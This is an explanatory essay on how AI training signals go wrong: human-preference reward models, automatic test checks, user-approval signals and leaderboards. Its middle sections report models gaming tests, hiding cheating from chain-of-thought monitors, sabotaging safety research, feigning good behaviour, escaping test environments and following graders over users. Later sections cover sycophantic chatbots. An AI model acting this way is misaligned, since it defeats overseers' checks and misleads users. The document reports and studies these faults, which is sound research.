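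Lambert mentions a possible remedy, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, in which one person writes the prompt and another judges the reply, so that the judge has no opinion of their own at stake. But raters usually hold a whole conversation with the model in real time and can't easily hand over to someone else at every turn.

On hard tasks, people may be no better at judging a reply than at writing one. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. Training on human approval made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

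### How a reward model wears out

Even with perfectly consistent raters, a lab would have to decide how far to optimize a chatbot against the reward model trained on their choices. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect of optimizing too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, trained a chatbot against each one, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

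The small model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in the gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, which measures how far training has moved the probabilities of different replies. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gains bigger, and a larger $\beta$ makes them run out sooner. $R$ peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

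With invented values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the peak comes at a distance of about 7.4. The last column shows a better reward model, with the same $\alpha$ but a lower $\beta$ of 0.08.

| Distance, $d$ | KL divergence | Gain, $\beta = 0.10$ | Gain, $\beta = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 7.4 | 55 | **0.74** | 1.04 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.62 | **1.21** |
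| 20 | 400 | 0.01 | **1.21** |

At a distance of 20, training against the first reward model has lost nearly all of its benefit. Training against the second is only slightly past its peak, which is at about 15.6, between the last two rows. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ in the experiments, so a lab can postpone the decline by spending more on the reward model. But the decline doesn't show up in the reward model's own score, and a real lab has no gold model, so it has to pay people for fresh judgements to find out where it is on the curve.

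Later researchers reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same data and relied on the more pessimistic scores, which almost eliminated the decline in some settings. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google (2023) found that this approach still fails when all the reward models have learned the same mistake, such as overrating a particular format. Other labs had begun training the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with this method, sometimes before the model had gone through the data once.

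Labs stop training early, penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, and buy new comparisons for the next round. These measures keep a flawed reward model useful as long as a lab needs only moderate training with it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, needed much more training.

### Why DeepSeek used answer keys

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with publicly downloadable weights. Its first stage, R1-Zero, learned mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning without a learned reward model. DeepSeek said it avoided one because, in very long training runs, the model being trained tends to exploit errors in the reward model, and retraining the reward model to fix them takes more computing power and complicates the process.

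R1-Zero's training rewards came from simple automatic checks. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a program compared it with the known answer. For a coding problem, a program ran the model's code against test cases. Another small reward encouraged the model to separate its reasoning from its answer. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

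DeepSeek's training method had the model write 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's score with the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a training signal of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43$, or about $+1.7$, and each wrong one gets about $-0.6$. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the four right ones, and nobody has to explain why they were right or rate how well they read.

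DeepSeek could make this change because the check was very easy to run and close to the target, since someone who wants the answer to a sum mostly wants the right answer. The lab also had a large supply of problems with known answers. Nothing comparable exists for a condolence letter, and DeepSeek went back to learned reward models when it trained the final R1 to be helpful and harmless in general conversation. According to its later account in *Nature*, it used those preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in that stage, because longer use led to reward hacking, scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

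This is good evidence for the measurement explanation, since DeepSeek adopted a better signal where it had one and kept the old signal elsewhere. But the change also made the model more capable, so the company did not have to give anything up.

Automatic checks have become slower to use as labs have moved to longer tasks. Lambert reproduces figures for a million attempts from one day of training at Microsoft AI. The median attempt took 7 minutes in mathematics and science but 93 minutes in software engineering, where the model typically went through 249 rounds of action and response. A single pass or fail at the end provides very little information about which steps were good.

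### Passing the test without doing the task

A test suite is still a proxy, because an incorrect program can pass it. Suppose a model has to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. The model could cheat by writing a function that returns "yes" only for 2024, or it could mistakenly write one that returns "yes" for every year divisible by four, which is wrong for 1900. Both functions would pass all three tests.

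Models that can edit files and run commands can cheat on tests more directly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a model in training that learned to end the test program early, so that the system recorded a pass before most tests had run. The model came to use this cheat on many of its training tasks. The researchers could see it because the model often wrote its plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it went on cheating but mentioned it less.

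Broken tasks make this much worse. Suppose a coding problem's tests contain an error, so no honest program can pass. If 15 of 16 attempts are honest, they all score 0, and the one that rewrites the tests scores 1. The average is 0.06. Because a success counts for more when it is rare in its group, the cheating attempt gets a training signal of about $+3.9$, more than twice as strong as the signal for a right answer in the earlier example.

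Newer models still cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a public digest of the safety document that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were lower than those of any earlier Anthropic model. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run on the same test system.

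Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how hard it is to keep such tasks out of training. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by piling disclaimers onto its answers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

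The honesty reward shows that a better target can also fail. Anthropic tried to reward something closer to what it wanted, but the model learned to produce outward signs of honesty, such as adding several caveats to every answer, which doesn't help readers tell which caveat matters.

By that spring, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments (tasks with the tools to attempt them and a way to score the result) faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work, and brought them back only after someone had fixed them. Some faulty ones still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

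### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that cheats on coding tests is a nuisance in itself, and the habit may spread beyond those tests, as Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then gave it reinforcement learning on real coding environments used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing only those in which the cheats would work.

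The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When asked to help with a codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, for example by building a weak detector for reward hacking. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was.

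Ordinary training on human preferences only partly fixed this. The model then behaved well in chat-like conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. It was much easier, and more effective, to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. One interpretation is that a model learns to break rules more generally when it cheats against instructions, but not when it has permission. Anthropic has since used this technique, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

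The experiment was deliberately extreme, because every environment could be cheated and the model had already read how to cheat. In 2026, Anthropic ran a test closer to its normal practice, training a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found vulnerable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model did nothing as severe, and neither did the public Claude models that Anthropic tested.

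These results became more pressing after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of the problem. The evidence for Anthropic's incidents is mixed. Anthropic later investigated one fault, a tendency to explain away signs that a target was real. It found no single cause, and the fault did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. Reward hacking can produce serious misbehaviour in an experiment, but how much it contributed to these break-ins is still uncertain.

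### Models that follow the grader

More generally, a model could pass its tests by working out what the grader checks and doing that. On most tasks, this produces the same behaviour as trying to help the user, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by giving models false information about what different people wanted.

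The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model. They trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred the opposite. They trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

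The grader and the user must have opposing preferences. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. A model that used double quotation marks because "the grader likes them" might also have been trying to please the user.

The team applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests that training specifically increased the grader's influence.

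In one evaluation of honesty, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | **78 points** |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The late version was therefore more honest than the early one if it had learned that honesty was rewarded, and far less honest if it had learned the reverse. An evaluation that rewarded honesty would have made the late version look safer.

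Højmark and colleagues also studied gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The normal version shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86. Learning to cheat seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general.

The released o3 had safety training, so these figures don't describe it. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on automatic checks. They had far less computing power than OpenAI, so grader-following may appear only after more training, but nobody has yet shown where it begins.

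### Why some habits spread in training

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a way to calculate which traits training will make more common. They call the method Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It breaks the change in how often a trait appears into the pressures that cause it, and the team checked it against several training set-ups and models.

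A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, where each kind of reply becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the change in a trait's average level is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar{r}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $r$ is the reward, and a bar means an average. Suppose 40% of a model's replies contain confident language. Of these, 60% pass the check, compared with 40% of the others. The average reward is 0.48 and the covariance is 0.048, so one round of training raises the share of confident replies by 0.10, from 40% to 50%.

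Training can increase confidence even if confidence doesn't cause better results. It may just be common in replies to easier questions. The paper's test of this used a small artificial model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Traits that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and traits that tended to accompany poor ones became rarer.

More varied training may make models more likely to focus on their graders, according to *Physics of RL*, a blog post that analyses a simple mathematical model. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 training attempts. If it spreads them evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be practised in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, the trick can be practised in only 10. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so that strategy can be practised in all 10,000 attempts either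 way. In the blog post's model, enough variety lets reasoning about reward prevail even when it is very rare at the start.

This is a problem for labs because they usually fix a narrow proxy by adding variety. More variety should still eliminate tricks such as memorising three test answers, but if the prediction holds for large models, it will also encourage the one behaviour that defeats every check.

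Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that training that checks only the final answer places no limit on how far a model's chain of thought can drift from normal language, and that limiting the drift also limits the reward the model can expect. DeepSeek had already seen mild drift in R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning. When the lab added a reward for using one language, the reasoning became easier to read but performance fell slightly. Researchers caught many of the cheats described above by reading the models' reasoning, so a lab that gives up readability for a higher score makes later faults harder to find.

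### What keeps both signals in place

Labs have known about several of these faults since 2022 or 2023, but they keep the signals partly because they have built so much around them. A lab that trains on comparisons has contracts with data companies, long written instructions for raters, and software that turns each weekly batch into a new reward model. Lambert advises having all of this ready before the first batch arrives, since data that doesn't fit the existing process soon goes stale. A new kind of feedback would need its own contracts, instructions and software, and the lab would have to build them while competitors kept improving the old ones.

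Automatic tests are similarly hard to give up, partly because they let engineers compare this month's model with last month's, and one company's model with another's. A lab that optimised for whether software was still useful a year later would have no earlier results to compare with, and might score worse on the coding tests that customers and investors read about. Machine translation researchers were in much the same position with the BLEU metric. Public leaderboards also compare companies' models on human preferences, which adds to the pressure to keep training on them.

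Outside researchers can't do much of the comparison for the labs. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no lab had released an open model together with all its human preference data and collection methods. Academic researchers often use older public collections instead, such as the roughly 118,000 conversations Anthropic released in 2022. They can show that a different signal works better on that data, but a lab may reasonably doubt that the result applies to its current model.

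Most importantly, patching a training signal usually takes less work than replacing it. A lab can subtract a penalty for length, average several reward models, add a sentence to a training prompt, or return to a version of the model saved three days earlier. Each patch fixes a fault someone has already noticed and keeps the signal's benefits. For tasks with no automatic check, many labs now keep the rest of the method but have another model do the grading, often against a written list of criteria.

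However, patches are taking more time and computing power. Anthropic's freeze lasted a month, and Lambert notes that, according to OpenAI, monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Anthropic says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

Labs have commercial reasons both to fix flawed training signals and to leave them in place. A company that sells coding tools loses customers if its model fakes test results, so it can expect to profit from improving the tests. But it also wants to release its next model soon. Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up with its training environments because the company was producing them faster than ever. Users may reward flattery, however, with good ratings and return visits, so a lab may lose business if it corrects a preference for agreement.

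Some labs have tried to reward good conduct directly. In 2026, OpenAI reported using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as fairness and honesty across subjects including health, law and business. Compared with a model that got the same amount of training without this data, the new model did better on more than 80% of over 50 other evaluations, by more than 9 percentage points on average. The improvement was large for a partial fix, and it carried over to tests unlike the training data. But the reward still comes from a grader, and the late version of o3 was also very honest when it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty.

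## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' approval?

Paid raters and automatic tests both stand in for the person who asked the question. A company with a popular chatbot can also learn directly from its users by tracking how they rate replies, which of two answers they choose, and whether they return the next day. This feedback costs the company almost nothing and shows what users like, so it seems closer to the target than a paid rater's opinion. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on it, and Meta has published the more detailed technical account of the results.

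### Meta's heart reactions

Meta AI users can hold a finger on a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. Hearts appealed to Meta's researchers as a training signal because they are linked with retention, hard to misread, and plentiful given the company's number of users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying. Few users differ by that much, since the typical user gives almost no hearts and someone ten points higher would give one to about one reply in ten.

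The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in A/B tests. The researchers therefore recommended using it in launch decisions as well as in training, alongside separate checks on accuracy and safety.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

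| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on paid raters' choices, and the safety figure comes from prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The aggressive version's 28% gain in hearts is far too large to be luck, but it amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and the version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is less certain, with a margin of error from under 1% to almost 19%.

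The last column shows reward hacking. People often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned to score goodbyes highly, although the pleasant conversation had probably earned the heart. The aggressive version began ending conversations for no reason with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

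Training on hearts also made the chatbot's replies more cheerful and added exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones. It also gave some appropriate refusals low scores, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering such examples out of the data barely helped, so Meta's researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate.

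The researchers judged the moderate version a healthy balance. They couldn't have concluded this from hearts alone, because the aggressive version did better on hearts. They needed the helpfulness score and their own reading of the replies to see what the aggressive version had lost. Meta had a commercial reason to care about this fault, since a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye may drive people away. A hack that kept people talking would have been easier to mistake for success. The paper suggests retention and trust as the next signals to train on.

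### How OpenAI launched a flattering model

OpenAI began to track ChatGPT's audience closely in early 2023, when it hired a company to measure how often people used the chatbot. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important metric.

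That month, engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and trained it on fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

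Changes that are harmless separately can add up in this way. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a café, and the old rewards score a candid answer 1.0 points above a flattering one. Three changes each add 0.4 points to the flattering answer. With only one change, the candid answer leads by 0.6, so each change passes when tested alone. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training makes the model more likely to flatter.

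Before launch, OpenAI's Model Behavior team tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check" and said the model felt off. HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, and staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In its milder public account, OpenAI said testers felt the model was "slightly" off and were mostly concerned about its tone and style.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The managers therefore had to weigh good A/B results against some experts' impressions. They chose the A/B results and finished releasing HH on 25 April.

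The test had little chance of exposing the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the chatbot had just been trained to earn. If users liked flattery during training, they would like it during the test too.

Outside the test, many of ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. People may enjoy praise for their own ideas and still find it ridiculous in someone else's screenshot. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and the next day the company began returning to an earlier version of the model.

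### What OpenAI learned from the rollback

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. But HH had also done well on daily return, the closest thing in the A/B test to a long-term measure. If OpenAI counts return visits as satisfaction, a longer-term target might also have favoured HH.

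The earlier version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have removed GG's improvements in mathematics, science and programming along with its flattery.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The promise matters more than the tests, because a new test covers only a fault that someone has already named, and HH's testers had noticed something wrong before anyone had measured it.

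Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so most of these cases can't be blamed on HH alone. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill without a chatbot, and OpenAI says it is still uncertain to what extent ChatGPT causes such problems.

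The company had already begun to study the effects of heavy use. With researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely people turn to a chatbot more often, but either way, frequent use is an unreliable sign that the product is helping the user.

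OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended counting return visits by saying they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is probably true for most users, since few people keep opening a tool that never helps them. But a version with more return visits isn't necessarily more useful. HH made users more likely to return daily, and OpenAI later said launching it was the wrong decision.

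### Growth goals and "user signals"

OpenAI began training on users' approval before it released GPT-4o in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Staff called training on these choices LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

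People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that early versions with heavy LUPO training hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected with the public, and GPT-4o brought a large rise in daily active users, which one person called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. So by the time of HH, OpenAI had been warned about the risk and had evidence that approval could rise without much gain in ability.

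In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

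That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set the goal of increasing daily active users by 5%. In early December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on a public leaderboard, Altman declared a "code red". In a memo, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave topping that leaderboard as an example of what he wanted.

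This sequence supports the incentive explanation better than the April launch does. In April, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and could say that it hadn't known how bad HH was. By December, it knew what user signals could do to a model and had a model in use that flattered users less, but it still sought to make more use of those signals when its growth was threatened.

OpenAI says it has changed its training so that user feedback can't become too powerful, and that it now balances this feedback against expert review and safety systems. Meta's experiment suggests that such a balance can work, because a small weight on hearts did much less damage than a large one. Complaints about GPT-5's manner were also evidence of what people wanted, so OpenAI had good reason not to ignore them. But OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives user feedback, so outsiders can't tell whether its training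 is closer to Meta's moderate version or its aggressive one.

ChatGPT missed a separate growth target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a later Wall Street Journal article cited by Bloomberg Law.

### Votes from strangers

The leaderboard in Altman's memo was LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena and now as Arena. Anyone can type a prompt on the site, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. A chatbot 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties, and one 17 points ahead should win about 52%.

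A vote on LMArena is weaker evidence of lasting benefit to the user than a heart in Meta AI, because the voter may be trying out the site and may never use the answer. But the score is public, investors and journalists follow it, and a lab can raise it without improving its product.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that LMArena let companies test unreleased models under false names and publish only the results they wanted. Meta had 27 such models on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Testing many models and keeping the best one raises the published score even if they are all equally good. If 27 identical models each get a score with a typical chance error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

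Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. LMArena calculates that choosing the best of 50 models would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It says any company may test as many models as the site has capacity for. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models were competing on the site.

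LMArena is right that new votes remove luck, but they don't remove the effect of choosing or training a model to suit the voters. If one of the 27 models wins because its replies are longer and friendlier, it will keep winning with new voters. LMArena argues that the site exists to help companies find the model people like best. That is fair if approval is the target, but if approval is only a proxy for usefulness, many honest votes can still reward a less useful model.

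Companies can also train on the questions LMArena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts like those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would also have rated the model higher. The experiment does show that a model can get much better at one site's kind of question without improving much in general.

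Meta's release of Llama 4 made the problem public. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. The version that people could download was different, and it later ranked 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its replies were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a "customized model to optimize for human preference".

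Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Voters on LMArena don't consistently reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the site's votes and two other collections of preferences. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Training on such votes could still turn a small preference into a strong habit, as it could with paid raters' choices. The findings suggest correcting for agreement only where the user is wrong.

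Labs now pay for detailed information about these votes. In September 2025, Arena began selling analyses of how its visitors respond to particular models. The Next Web (2026) reported that sales were running at $30 million a year by December and had more than tripled by the following June. Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). Arena has a business reason to keep the scores credible, but it also earns money from the companies it ranks. Its analyses have made it easier for those companies to study strangers' approval and optimise for it.

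### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

Several experiments suggest that users often like flattery, so competition may not reduce it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes tests in which people got advice on personal conflicts. Those who received sycophantic replies rated them as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the relationship than people who had talked to a model told not to flatter them. A thumbs-up button would have recorded their approval but not this effect on their relationships.

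In a later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful, so they seem to have wanted something other than advice.

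The best evidence on the other side is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). It asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and what to forecast for the stock market. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and some to the same chatbot with instructions to be more sycophantic.

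Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% already supported the way the user was leaning. Even so, people who started out leaning in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. Their accuracy also improved on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the advice to push people further apart. One explanation is that users discount the agreement because they know chatbots tend to agree with them, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments.

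In the more sycophantic version, the share of supportive arguments rose to 77%, and nearly all of the effect on decisions disappeared. Users rated this version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a difference that could be due to chance. The model they had talked to made a larger difference, as users were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

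These studies' results conflict less than they seem to. The first two compared flattering chatbots with neutral or critical ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one. People may want some validation and lose interest when they get too much. The subject probably matters too, since someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want more sympathy than someone choosing investments.

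If there is such a point, a lab that optimises for approval will move towards it and then stop, which is less alarming than a race to flatter users as much as possible. But the level users like best may not serve them best. In the investment experiment, extra flattery removed most of the chatbot's influence on people's decisions but hardly changed their ratings of it. All of these experiments measured approval after short conversations, so they can't show how months of daily validation would affect people's judgement or their loyalty to the product.

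### How flattering current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading ones as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's position than against it. This imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024. The test shows neither a steady rise in flattery from competition for users nor a measurable drop from the companies' promises since April 2025.

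The test covers only the first reply to each of 60 messages about economic decisions. ChatGPT's worst failures came in long, personal conversations, sometimes when it had a memory of earlier ones. A model could improve greatly in such conversations without its score on this test changing. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that researchers still know little about how well scores on sycophancy tests match people's experience of using a chatbot.

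Most of the evidence on those harder conversations comes from OpenAI. The company says changes to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut the share of replies that broke its mental health guidelines by 65%. The MIT lab that worked with OpenAI on the earlier study also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises. The model was weaker when users described feeling addicted to a chatbot, which is when good advice would most directly reduce return visits.

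OpenAI's dependence on consumers' approval may be falling for other reasons. Calcalist's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* describes plans to shift effort from the consumer market to programming tools and business customers, after Anthropic's success with businesses. A company that buys a programming tool can check whether the software works, so it is better protected against flattery than someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage.

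## Can written principles and AI graders replace the older signals?

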